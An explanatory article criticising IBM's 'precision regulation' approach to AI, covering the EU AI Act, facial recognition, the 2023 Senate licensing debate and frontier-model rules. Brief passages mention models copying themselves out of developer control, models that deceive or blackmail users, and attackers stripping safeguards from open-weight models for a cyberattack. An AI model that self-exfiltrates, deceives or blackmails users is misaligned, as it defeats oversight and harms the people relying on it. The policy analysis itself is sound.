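# Criticism of IBM's case for "precision regulation" of AI

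## What IBM meant by precision regulation, 2019 to 2022

Precision regulation is IBM's name for rules that target specific high-risk uses of artificial intelligence, and the companies best placed to prevent harm from them, rather than the technology itself. IBM applied the phrase to facial recognition in 2019, turned it into a general proposal for AI in January 2020, and has lobbied for it in Washington and Brussels since. Since 2023, when an IBM executive testified before the US Senate, the company has also opposed licensing, which would require developers to get government permission before developing or releasing certain AI models. Critics say the policy serves IBM's business and leaves no one responsible for the risks of the most capable models.

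IBM sells AI mainly to other organisations, and those customers largely decide what the AI is for. In its remarks on its 2025 results, IBM described its opportunity as making it easy for clients to build AI around their own data and processes. It put its cumulative business in generative AI at over $12.5 billion, more than $10.5 billion of it consulting. If the law puts duties on whoever chooses the use, many of those duties fall on IBM's customers. Not all of them do, and IBM has a stake in the rules for these systems too, since it earns so much from helping clients build them.

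Christopher Padilla, a former under secretary of commerce in the George W. Bush administration, ran IBM's lobbying. He joined the company on 31 March 2009, according to Roll Call's *IBM Hires Ex-Bush Aide for Lobbying* (2009). He led government affairs for 15 years, with staff in 36 countries, until he retired in 2024, and now works for the consultancy Brunswick Group (*Christopher Padilla*).

### The January 2020 proposal

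The proposal came from Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, co-directors of the IBM Policy Lab, the company's in-house policy group. They published it on 21 January 2020, a day before IBM's then chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hosted a panel on technology regulation at Davos. Hagemann and Leclerc (2020), in *IBM calls for precision regulation on AI*, listed five "policy imperatives" for companies:

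1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for the company's internal guidance and compliance.
2. Apply different rules to different risks. Every company makes a quick assessment of a system's potential for harm. For a high-risk use it makes a detailed one, documents it, keeps it for a minimum period and lets auditors check it.
3. Disclose the AI. Consumers and businesses should know what a system is for, though the company need not reveal source code or trade secrets.
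4. Explain the AI. Where a system's output could significantly affect a person, the company should be able to account for how the system reached it, and should keep records of the data that went in.
5. Test for bias, before sale or deployment and again afterwards.

In IBM's scheme, how strict each duty is depends on the system's risk and the company's role. IBM proposed to judge risk by the intended use, the degree of automation and how heavily the end user relies on the system. A "provider" contributes research, tools or programming interfaces, while an "owner" trains, manages or operates the model that goes into commercial use, and a company can be both.

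Under that division, training is the owner's role. This suits a bank that trains a credit model on its own customers' records, but it fits poorly when a company trains one very general model and rents it out to thousands of customers it has never met. Most of the later argument is about such companies.

The proposal was also lighter than the word "regulation" suggests. Hagemann and Leclerc wrote that companies could test their systems "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements". Companies would instead follow voluntary standards developed with help from bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Governments would encourage adoption, perhaps by offering "safe harbor" protection from some legal liability. Existing anti-discrimination law would still apply to automated decisions. IBM went a little further in its Davos press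 release, which MC Press Online ran as *Davos Panel Hosted By IBM CEO Ginni Rometty Explores Precision Regulation*, and proposed government spot checks on higher-risk uses.

Padilla told Brody and Carville (2020), in *The next frontier in tech policy*, that if companies just said no or waited, governments would probably end up reacting to some event, and "then you will get more of a prescriptive, top-down regulation." He added that complying with standards could become a selling point and perhaps lower a company's legal liability. Brody and Carville described the aim as rules stricter than industry would write alone and looser than governments might impose. They also noted that IBM's sales had just shrunk for five straight quarters, and that leading this debate offered it a way to regain attention. Padilla had therefore partly acknowledged from the start the commercial motive that critics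 later alleged, though that motive doesn't make the policy wrong.

### The poll

IBM supported the proposal with a poll in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred precision regulation, and fewer than 10% in either place supported "broad regulation". IBM's press release disclosed that the company had commissioned the poll. Morning Consult surveyed 3,259 adults in the United States and six European countries between 8 and 13 January 2020 for *Technology Regulation, Climate Change, and AI* (2020). The problem with the poll is its question, which asked people to choose between an approach to technology in general that "carefully targets policy to address harmful uses of technology" and one that "bans the use of the entire technology".

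Given that wording, it is surprising that the first option didn't get more support. About 31% of the Americans and 21% of the Europeans said they didn't know. Respondents had no option between targeted rules and a total ban, so they could not choose, for example, mandatory testing of powerful models or a licence requirement. The figure shows that few people want to ban whole technologies, but it is not evidence that they prefer rules on uses to rules on models.

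Other answers in the same survey are more useful. They show that 60% of Americans and 70% of Europeans supported regulating AI, and that 65% of Americans and 74% of Europeans supported testing AI systems for fairness, bias, robustness and security before sale or deployment. Morning Consult did not limit the testing question to risky uses.

### Who owes what

Suppose a company trains a general language model, which a bank uses to screen loan applicants and a furniture shop uses to draft emails. The company is the model's developer, and the bank and the shop are its deployers.

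Under use-based regulation, the rules that apply to an AI system depend on what it is used for. Lending can ruin someone's finances, so a bank that uses AI to decide on loans has to assess the risk, test for discrimination, tell applicants about the AI and explain refusals. A shop that uses AI for something low-risk has few or no duties. The developer may have to give the bank documentation and help, or do some of the testing, depending on how lawmakers draft the rules.

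Model-based regulation applies to a model because of its own properties, such as its capabilities or the computing power used to train it. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer must, for example, test it for dangerous abilities and report the results, whether customers use it for loans or for emails. The bank and the shop have no extra duties. If the model falls below the threshold, the developer has none either, even though the effect on a rejected loan applicant is the same.

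Licensing is stricter because the developer needs the government's permission before either the bank or the shop can get the model.

A government can adopt more than one of these at once. For example, it can set lending rules for banks and testing rules for developers. Much of the criticism of IBM comes from people who want both.

### IBM and the EU's draft AI Act

The European Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 was close to what IBM had asked for. It sorted AI systems by risk and put the heaviest duties on those with a high-risk intended purpose. In its submission to the Commission, IBM praised the draft for "regulating specific uses of AI systems and not the AI technology itself". It supported the bans on certain practices and the rule that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system, but it also asked for changes.

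The most important proposals concerned general-purpose tools. IBM wanted the definition of an AI system to exclude "building block" tools that customers use to make their own systems, such as its Watson Studio, a workspace for data scientists. It also proposed a new clause under which suppliers of software components and "pre-trained models" would not count as providers. The draft Act used "provider" differently from IBM's 2020 paper, to mean the company that carries the high-risk duties. Under IBM's proposals, the bank in the loan example would carry those duties if it turned the general model into a lending system, and the developer would have to cooperate with it.

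IBM argued that the drafters already intended this division and only needed to state it more clearly. It acknowledged its own interest, calling the matter "of particular concern" because many of its products were general-purpose tools that customers train on their own data. Its position was narrower than that of Hagemann and Leclerc, who had written a year earlier that every organisation in an AI system's development shared some responsibility for making it fair and secure.

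Some of the other requests were plainly reasonable. The draft required training data "free of errors", which no large dataset is, and IBM suggested vetting the data to industry standards instead. IBM also objected to classing every AI tool in human resources as high-risk and wanted the Commission to separate them by use case. This applies precision regulation consistently, though it also lets companies contest the boundary of every category. IBM also asked the Commission to delete market surveillance authorities' power to request source code, arguing that disclosure would endanger trade secrets and that inspectors didn't need the code.

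The early objection to this approach was that some systems have no single intended use. During the negotiations, the Future of Life Institute (2022), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argued that an image system that detects signs of skin cancer has an intended purpose, as does one that finds potholes in roads. A system that can do both has two quite different purposes, and a general-purpose system may have many more, including some that its maker never intended. Regulators who classify systems by purpose therefore can't classify a general-purpose system until a customer chooses a use for it.

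Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022) also records the institute's argument that companies can put these systems to new uses much faster than the EU can pass new laws, because the systems are software. The institute argued too that an Act covering only the uses would be unfair to European companies, which would bear the responsibility for safety without the creators of the underlying systems. In October 2022 ten civil society groups, including Access Now and European Digital Rights, made a similar case in a letter recorded in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022). They wanted developers and deployers to share the duties according to their control, resources and capabilities, and pointed out that the few developers of such systems were very well resourced.

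IBM warned that unclear duties would stifle innovation. ALLAI, a group that works on responsible AI, warned that leaving general-purpose systems out of the AI Act could also stifle it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022).

The campaigners were criticising use-based rules in general, and they addressed the EU's lawmakers rather than IBM. But their criticisms applied directly to the exemption IBM had asked for. They also raised them while the debate over the Act was concentrated on AI with a fixed purpose, a focus that *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) still noted in June 2023.

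### Facial recognition, the first test

IBM applied its approach to facial recognition before proposing anything for AI as a whole. In November 2019, as San Francisco and other cities were restricting the technology, Hagemann and Christina Montgomery, the company's chief privacy officer, argued against blanket bans in IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*. They distinguished three technologies. Face detection determines whether a face is present. Facial authentication compares a face with one stored profile, as when a phone unlocks. Facial matching searches for a face in a database of many people, and carries the most risk. They wanted mass surveillance and racial profiling prohibited, and called for consent before authentication, export controls on matching systems, and regular public reports on police use.

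Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) pointed out that IBM was selling facial recognition at the time and stood to gain from keeping the market open. Matt Cagle of the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California told Axios that the plan would "clear the way for the deployment of this authoritarian technology in our communities". Montgomery answered that the public had to trust the technology: "Absent the trust, you're going to see calls for bans."

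Seven months later, IBM appeared to leave the facial recognition market. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, chief executive Arvind Krishna told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software" (Axios, *IBM is exiting the face recognition business*, 2020). *IBM will no longer develop facial recognition technology* (Peters, 2020) reported that the company would also stop developing and researching the technology.

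That September, IBM's Padilla, who had once run US export controls at the Commerce Department, urged the department to restrict exports of "one to many" facial matching systems (Shepardson, 2020, *IBM Says U.S. Should Adopt New Export Controls on Facial Recognition Systems*). He presented this as an example of precision regulation, with the tightest limits on the most dangerous uses and users.

On 28 June 2023, IBM's British subsidiary signed a contract to run a biometric matching platform for the UK government. The Home Office (2023) listed five stages of work in the award notice. The early stages deal mostly with fingerprints, the middle ones add face matching for immigration and passports, and the last is "facial matching for law enforcement". The Home Office first valued the contract at £65.7 million and later corrected this to £54.7 million.

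The platform does one-to-many matching, which IBM had in 2020 called the kind most open to abuse. Kojo Kyerewaa of Black Lives Matter UK told Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, that IBM was willing to "step over the body and memory of George Floyd" for a contract. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International said that no use of one-to-many facial recognition is compatible with human rights law. IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict with the 2020 promise. He said the platform helps police and immigration officers identify suspects against a database and can't take in video, which systems for picking faces out of a crowd would typically need.

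Mufti's defence rests on how the technology is used. This is consistent with the 2019 paper, in which Montgomery and Hagemann accepted police matching as long as the police reported on it and a human checked the results. Mahmoudi rejects that reasoning because, in Amnesty's view, no use of the technology is acceptable. It is harder to settle whether IBM broke its promise, which covered only "general purpose" facial recognition. IBM had used the term in its policy paper without defining it, as Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* noted, and defining it after the contract would have looked like changing the promise to fit.

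## The dispute over licensing and IBM's lobbying, 2023 to mid-2024

On 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee asked three witnesses how Congress should regulate AI. They were Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery, by then IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of the technology. IBM had presented its 2020 proposal as the sensible alternative to bans. Altman called for licensing, which was harder for IBM to argue against than a ban because it would prohibit nothing and the proposal came from a company that would need a licence itself.

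### The Senate hearing

According to the official transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman wanted a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself out of its developer's control, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman said computing power was the easiest way to set the threshold, though regulators would have to adjust it as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred to base it on what a model can do, such as help someone create a new biological agent. Startups, researchers and open-source projects below the threshold would face lighter rules.

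Montgomery restated much of IBM's 2020 proposal, but she now wanted Congress to define the high-risk uses and to make impact assessments and disclosure compulsory. *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (Montgomery, 2023) compared AI to a wrench, which people use both to assemble desks and to build aeroplanes, though the rules for those products don't depend mainly on the wrench. She called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its application.

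The comparison suits a bank's credit model but is less convincing for the systems Altman had in mind, which, unlike a wrench, could teach a user how to make a pathogen. In one place, Montgomery's own statement also went beyond regulating uses and proposed a light form of model-based regulation. She wanted the law to make developers disclose how they built a model, how it performs and what data they trained it on, and she didn't limit that duty to high-risk uses.

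Senator Lindsey Graham pressed Montgomery hardest. Graham said that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence, and Altman and Marcus both agreed that AI needed an agency. Montgomery said, "I don't think so." When Graham asked whether a company should need a licence to produce one of these tools, she replied, "some of them, potentially, yes." IBM later opposed any licensing regime. But her answer is weak evidence that IBM ever favoured licences, because Graham was constantly interrupting her as she tried to return to defining risks.

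Senator Mazie Hirono made the better objection when she told Montgomery that the same AI tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, and that she didn't see how regulation based on uses would distinguish between the two. The Future of Life Institute had raised a similar problem in Brussels, but Hirono's example is harder for IBM to answer because someone committing election fraud won't file an impact assessment, as a bank that uses AI for lending can. Hirono wasn't readily persuaded by licensing either, and said she couldn't yet imagine a scheme that would cover so much.

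Other senators doubted that existing regulators could do the job IBM wanted to give them. Chris Coons said these regulators lacked resources and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed. Cory Booker asked if she could imagine a need for a specialised, nimble agency, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." When pressed on whether Congress should create one, she encouraged it to acquire the skills and resources to regulate uses and to understand emerging risks.

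Marcus didn't criticise IBM by name, but he rejected leaving AI to existing law and agencies, because the risks were too numerous and the technology was moving too fast. He wanted a review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration gives new medicines. In written answers a month later, Marcus (2023), in *Replies to Senate Queries*, added scale of deployment as a trigger, which neither IBM nor Altman had proposed. A small research release might need only simple registration. A company releasing a system to the public on a large scale would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough, for outside experts to examine. He also wanted licences and watermarks for all deployed generative systems, so that people could trace harm back to a company.

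Montgomery's written answers, dated 5 June, were more guarded than her testimony. At the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley proposed letting anyone harmed by AI sue. Senator Richard Blumenthal said this fitted the duty of care Montgomery had suggested, and she replied, "Yes, that's exactly right." Three weeks later, Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, asked for enforcement by expert agencies "rather than through a private right of action". She also asked for preemption of state laws and said AI needed no new liability framework, since the courts could mostly settle liability under existing common law. She did propose a way to find gaps in regulators' powers, which partly answers Coons.

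### Three tenets and an analogy with chips

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, later reduced the company's policy to three tenets: governments should regulate AI risk, not AI algorithms; hold the companies that create and deploy AI accountable, with no immunity from liability; and support open innovation instead of a licensing regime. Krishna wrote that licensing would raise costs, hurt smaller companies and open-source developers, and "cement the market power of a few players". In April 2025 he urged the same three tenets on the Philippine government, according to the Daily Tribune's *IBM urges gov't to craft smart AI regulation* (2025).

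In a May 2024 interview reported in Jacobino's *Why IBM's CEO says don't regulate AI technology*, Krishna wanted to "make people who develop models accountable for what the models can do". Judging by Montgomery's answers to the Senate, this second tenet mostly means accountability under existing law after harm has happened, although it sounds like a concession to people who worry about powerful models. Krishna's own examples, an employer whose AI discriminates and a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud, both involve an identifiable company and a specific use.

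Krishna supported the first tenet by comparing AI to semiconductors. He wrote that "we have never licensed the invention of new chips" and that governments instead regulate "when, where, and how those products are used".

The first half is right, in that US companies don't need a licence to invent a chip. The second half leaves out the rules that matter most for AI chips. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports of these chips to China, and a year later it began requiring permission to export even certain consumer graphics processors, according to the think tank CNAS (2024). High-performance AI chips have their own classes on the export-control list, 3A090 and 4A090 (CSIS, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*). An exporter therefore has to check how powerful a chip is, not just what the buyer plans to do with it. Trade lawyers at the Global Trade Law Blog wrote of semiconductors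 that "nothing so common is as tightly controlled".

In IBM's defence, these rules also depend on where the chip is going, and they don't stop an American company from buying one at home. A similar rule for AI would let developers train any model they liked and require permission only to send the most powerful ones to certain countries. That is much lighter than what Altman asked for, but it still regulates a product by its properties. The Biden administration introduced such a rule in January 2025, requiring licences to export the trained parameters, or weights, of closed models above a threshold of computing power. An analyst quoted by Reason said no existing model reached the threshold, and Freethink's *Governing AGI* records that the Trump administration later rescinded the framework. So the chip analogy is an argument against licensing the invention of models, but it doesn't show that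 governments should ignore how powerful a model is, which IBM's Padilla knew as a former head of US export controls.

### Who would pay and who would gain

Critics suspect that IBM's policy serves its business, in part because use-based rules put many of the duties on IBM's customers, such as businesses that build and run AI with watsonx, a set of tools IBM had announced a week before the hearing. When Senator Richard Durbin asked how to protect children from AI, Montgomery wanted rules aimed at "those entities that are actually deploying AI systems that interact with individuals". That would not usually mean IBM, since it has no consumer platform.

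Customers with new duties then need help meeting them, which IBM also sells. In the World Economic Forum's *Why protecting an open AI ecosystem should be a cornerstone* (2024), an IBM research executive recommended governance software that keeps a company compliant as rules change, and gave IBM's product as the example. IBM doesn't gain from every rule on deployers, because heavy duties could put customers off buying AI. It gains most from rules strict enough to require software and consulting without making customers abandon their AI projects.

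The charge that IBM acted out of self-interest is weaker when applied to the direct costs of licensing, which would fall on developers. Under Altman's high threshold, those developers would be OpenAI, Google and a few others. "The regulatory pressure should be on us," Altman told the senators. IBM's own models might never reach that threshold, in which case IBM would save little by defeating licensing and might even benefit from the burden it put on rivals. Under a low threshold, IBM would need licences itself.

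IBM's larger stake is probably in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Withdrawing a licence can shut down a model that runs only on its developer's servers, but not one that thousands of people have copied, so a careful regulator would hesitate to license powerful open-weight models. IBM earns money by adapting models for clients, and good free models make that work cheaper and weaken rivals who sell access to closed ones. This is an inference from IBM's business, but it explains the company's opposition to licensing better than the fees do.

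In *IBM CEO*, an interview from autumn 2023, Krishna acknowledged that the liability he supported would also expose IBM, but said the exposure was limited, partly because IBM mainly builds models for other companies.

The companies asking for licences had their own motives. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, also asked for licences for advanced models at a Senate hearing in September 2023 (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). A licence that costs millions to obtain protects the companies that can afford it. Altman had warned in May against burdens that a company like OpenAI could handle and a smaller one couldn't, and Marcus called the danger regulatory capture. Both sides had a financial interest, so we can't judge from their motives whether licensing is a good idea.

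### The case for and against licensing

The best argument for licensing is that it applies before a model is released, while the developer still has sole control of it and can test for dangerous abilities. Liability and use-based rules depend on finding a responsible company, and a criminal who misuses a general model may be impossible to find or unable to pay. Krishna acknowledged the risk of such misuse before the UK's 2023 AI safety summit, when he told Armitage (2023), of the *Sunday Times*, that terrorism, bioterrorism and cyberattacks using AI were "a good topic to worry about".

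Krishna argued against licensing on the grounds that rules on the technology would simply drive development abroad. At the hearing, Blumenthal said a new agency would be no match for the companies unless it had scientific expertise as well as money. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that a lot of training doesn't in itself make a model intelligent or risky. This is an argument against thresholds based on computing power, but not against the capability tests Altman preferred.

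Some of the doubts came from people who did not sell AI models. Marcus, an academic, supported licensing but warned of regulatory capture, much as IBM did. In March 2024 the Open Technology Institute (2024), part of the think tank New America, joined 46 other civil society organisations and academics in asking Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo to protect openness in AI. The institute argued that open models were good for competition, security research and public accountability. It also wanted transparency and accountability rules for all foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products, whether open or closed. One can therefore oppose restrictions on open models and still want model-based regulation, though IBM tends to present opposition to both as a single position.

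### The AI Alliance and Padilla's reply

On 5 December 2023, IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance, a group promoting open AI development that later opposed several state AI bills. Its members included Dell, Sony, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, universities and startups. In a commentary the same day, Darío Gil, IBM's director of research, warned of "consolidated control of AI, driven by a small number of companies". He promised instead an open approach that "belongs to the many, not the few", although the project was itself led by two large companies. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic already had their own group, the Frontier Model Forum.

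Padilla told the Associated Press that the rivals were taking "a classic regulatory capture approach of trying to raise fears about open-source innovation" (O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*). He said Microsoft had taken this approach for decades against open-source programs that competed with Windows and Office.

This is a reasonable point about competition. Even Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had said there were "near-term and commercial incentives against open source". But Padilla's reply doesn't address the safety objection. Two of the people who raised that objection in the same article, though not in response to Padilla and without naming IBM, had no product to protect. David Evan Harris, a scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, said that current models could already help to spread disinformation in elections, and that scientists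 have good reason to think twice about sharing the details of big discoveries. Camille Carlton of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit, said that releasing these models to the public without guardrails was "completely irresponsible".

To meet their objection, Padilla would have had to argue that open models are not dangerous enough to restrict, that their benefits outweigh the danger, or that some other rule would contain it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, had noted that once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can remove its safeguards. Whether Microsoft profits from people knowing this does not affect whether it is true. The comparison with Windows and Office doesn't help either, because a free word processor threatened Microsoft's sales, not public safety.

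IBM's interest in openness also drew criticism. Wladawsky-Berger (2023), a former IBM executive, quoted scholars who argued that companies were using openness as "a rhetorical wand" in their lobbying, and that readers should judge such claims in light of the interests behind them. He also recalled IBM's embrace of Linux, the free operating system, in the 2000s. Padilla's suspicion of Microsoft can therefore be applied to IBM with little change.

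The government's first response was closer to IBM's view. In a July 2024 report required by the executive order, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency recommended that the government keep supporting open models while gathering the information it would need to change that policy later, according to Tech Policy Press. This recommendation addresses the safety objection better than Padilla did, because it allows the policy to change if the evidence does.

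### The campaign in Washington

By early 2024, supporters of open models felt they had joined the debate late. Axios reported in February that Altman had met dozens of lawmakers and that his support for licensing was a "red flag" to the open-source community. Ben Horowitz of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told Axios, "Shame on us for not being in the conversation enough in the first round."

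Three months later, Politico reported that a loosely coordinated campaign led by IBM and Meta seemed to be winning the second round of the dispute. The campaign also included the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller startups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its members argued that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. Politico wrote that the campaign had already caused key lawmakers to soften their rhetoric.

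Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair of the House AI Task Force, had earlier declared himself "freaked out" by frontier models. "Okay, maybe we should be scared," he told Politico, but he said he would need to know what harm Congress was trying to stop in order to legislate. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, called licences for frontier AI "the wrong path". After months of conversations with IBM and its allies, he said that colleagues had become more realistic and that AI's harms did not include "an army of evil robots rising up to take over the world".

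Politico showed that the lobbying came before these remarks, but that doesn't prove it caused them. Scepticism about a licensing agency was already evident at the May 2023 hearing, where Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and Blumenthal counted five regulatory failures for every success. A careful legislator might also ask for a specific threat, as Lieu did, without any prompting from IBM, and supporters of licensing could have answered him with evidence. Obernolte's reference to robots caricatured their case, which was mostly about misuse and loss of control over software.

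IBM and Andreessen Horowitz shared an outside lobbyist, Bruce Mehlman, according to Bloomberg Government. But lobbyists often have many clients, and alliances in Washington overlap. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that the members of the Software Alliance, a trade group that worked to educate Congress about AI, included IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. IBM was fighting the other two over licences.

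The public record doesn't show how much IBM spent on the licensing dispute. US lobbying filings give a company's total spending and list the issues it raised, but they don't break the spending down by issue. Henshall (2024), in *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, found that the number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 158 in 2022 to 451 in 2023. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent over $10 million on lobbying of all kinds, significantly more than other organisations. If IBM led the campaign, it did so without outspending the biggest companies on the other side. AI lobbying by all companies has since grown, reaching a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026).

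### Padilla's retirement

Padilla announced his retirement in June 2024, a month after Politico's article. In its exit interview with him, Axios called IBM one of the loudest voices in shaping regulation. Padilla mentioned AI only in passing. He said IBM had become "a hybrid cloud and AI company", and he listed AI with semiconductors and quantum computing among the technologies on which governments now saw the need to cooperate, adding that cooperation "doesn't mean global regulation". He expected IBM to make the same policy points whoever won that year's presidential election. He regretted that he had sometimes lost internal battles for more resources and more freedom for his staff.

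He didn't mention licensing, open models, frontier risks or precision regulation in the published interview. Axios edited and condensed the conversation and asked mostly about his career, trade and the election, so the omission isn't evidence that he had changed his mind.

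## Whether rules on uses can cover frontier models, 2024 to 2025

Senator Hirono exposed one gap in precision regulation in May 2023, when she asked IBM how rules on uses would separate a joke from election fraud. Two months later, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described several more. It defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though the paper doesn't represent their employers' views.

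Anderljung and colleagues gave three reasons why frontier models might need rules of their own. Dangerous abilities can emerge unexpectedly and escape detection. Once a developer makes a model widely available, it is hard to stop people misusing it. Models can also spread quickly, which helps people get around safeguards. They therefore wanted regulators to be involved from development onwards, with compulsory reporting and standards for assessing risk. The ways they considered to enforce those standards included licensing and an authority that could punish violations.

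They wanted frontier rules to complement action on existing harms, and did not oppose rules on uses. They thought more targeted regulation might suit narrow tools, such as a model that designs toxic compounds. They also acknowledged that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a law, a problem that legislators in California and New York later had to solve.

### What rules on uses miss

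Some dangers arise before anyone puts a model to a regulated use. A thief could copy the model's weights from the developer's computers, or the model could do damage during testing. Rules on uses would not yet apply, because the model would have no customers and would not be handling loan or job applications.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan added cases in which the danger doesn't come from the model. A foreign government might steal a developer's secret training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. They acknowledged that rules on uses could handle some internal risks. For instance, if a developer used its own model to trade on financial markets, a law on AI trading could apply to the developer as it would to anyone else.

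Other dangers come from users who ignore the rules, like the fraudster in Hirono's example, or from abilities and tendencies that the deployer can't inspect or remove. A bank can check whether its system turns down too many applicants from one neighbourhood, but it is unlikely to discover that the model tends to deceive people, because that tendency would come from training, which the bank never saw. Lawmakers could make the developer test the model for the bank, but a use-based law would require tests relevant to lending, and deception matters whatever the customer is doing. Users may be the victims, as Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out, so it makes little sense to rely on them to control a system that might blackmail them.

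The strength of this argument depends on how likely such behaviour is. Ball and Ramakrishnan called the experimental evidence on deception preliminary and contested. They saw the uncertainty itself as a reason to regulate developers, because without regulation the public learns about these risks mainly from what the companies choose to investigate.

### Regulating the company instead

IBM defends its approach as better for innovation. Ball and Ramakrishnan disputed that too, though they were criticising use-based rules in general, not IBM. Their main example was House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that materially affected people's access to jobs or to services such as banking. On their reading, an employer that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the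 platform's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. The employer in their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but the point holds for a larger one.

This is partly a complaint about bad drafting. IBM had asked the EU to distinguish between AI tools in human resources by use case, which would avoid the worst of these drafting problems. But legislators can only draw such distinctions for uses they foresee, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubted that anyone could foresee most uses of a general-purpose model.

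They were just as critical of model-based rules, especially those with thresholds for the computing power used in training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and does better when it has more computing power to do so. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly fell below the threshold that California legislators had just approved. The computing power used in training is also hard to measure. A law would have to specify, for example, whether to count failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data. Lawmakers could instead regulate any model that shows dangerous abilities, but developers would then have a reason not to look for those abilities.

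Ball and Ramakrishnan instead proposed entity-based regulation, in which the rules depend on the kind of company that develops the model. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Such a company might have to report regularly on dangerous abilities in any of its models, including unreleased ones. Regulators wouldn't have to decide whether an updated model counted as a new one. American financial law already works partly this way, setting different requirements for institutions of different sizes.

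A company could try to escape regulation by splitting its spending between subsidiaries, but courts and regulators can treat related companies as one. The more serious weakness is that dangerous abilities may spread to developers that spend far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan raised this problem themselves and admitted they did not have "any very good answer".

### One open-weight model, three kinds of rule

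Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model that is very good at finding flaws in software. A stranger downloads it, removes its safeguards with a little extra training, and uses it to shut down a city's water supply.

If a stranger used a published general model to cut off a water company's supply, use-based regulation would probably give the model's developer no duties, because publishing a general model isn't in itself a high-risk use. The deployer would be the attacker, who wouldn't carry out an impact assessment. The attack is already a crime, so the police could arrest the attacker if they identified them, but only after the water had stopped. The water company may have duties for any AI it uses itself, but those wouldn't cover the attacker's use.

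Model-based regulation could make the developer test the model before release. A good test would remove the safeguards, as the stranger did, and measure how much the model could then help an attacker. If the results were alarming, the developer could keep the weights private and offer the model only through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse. But a model that was cheap to train might fall below the threshold, in which case the developer would not have to test it.

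Under entity-based regulation, the cost of this one model doesn't matter. If the developer spends more than $1 billion a year on AI, its duties cover all its models, and it would probably have to disclose what this one could do. It might still be able to publish the weights, depending on which duties lawmakers choose, a question Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately left open. A startup or university would have no duties under this kind of law.

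No law can reliably recall published weights, so the advantage of regulating developers depends on what they do before release and whether their tests can detect the danger.

### What the industry answered

Opponents of model-based rules have good replies to parts of this criticism. In August 2024 a business coalition attacked California's frontier-model bill, SB 1047, for "regulating the technology itself". The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) compared a model to a powerful engine, whose maker can't guarantee that nobody will build a dangerous car around it.

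The comparison rests on the idea that risk depends on context, which is true of many harms, such as unfair lending. In the cyberattack, though, the stranger can create the dangerous context at will and needs the model for the ability to carry out the attack. The comparison also exaggerated the liability that the bill would impose. The coalition's engine maker is "automatically liable" for harm, but further down the same page the coalition acknowledged that the bill required "reasonable care".

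The objection to computing thresholds is stronger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan shared it. The coalition pointed out that a cheap, efficient model could cause critical harm and still escape the bill, and within weeks the release of o1-mini showed how capable a small model could be. But this objection supports a better threshold rather than rules on uses, which would leave the developers of both expensive and cheap models with no duty to test for cyberattacks.

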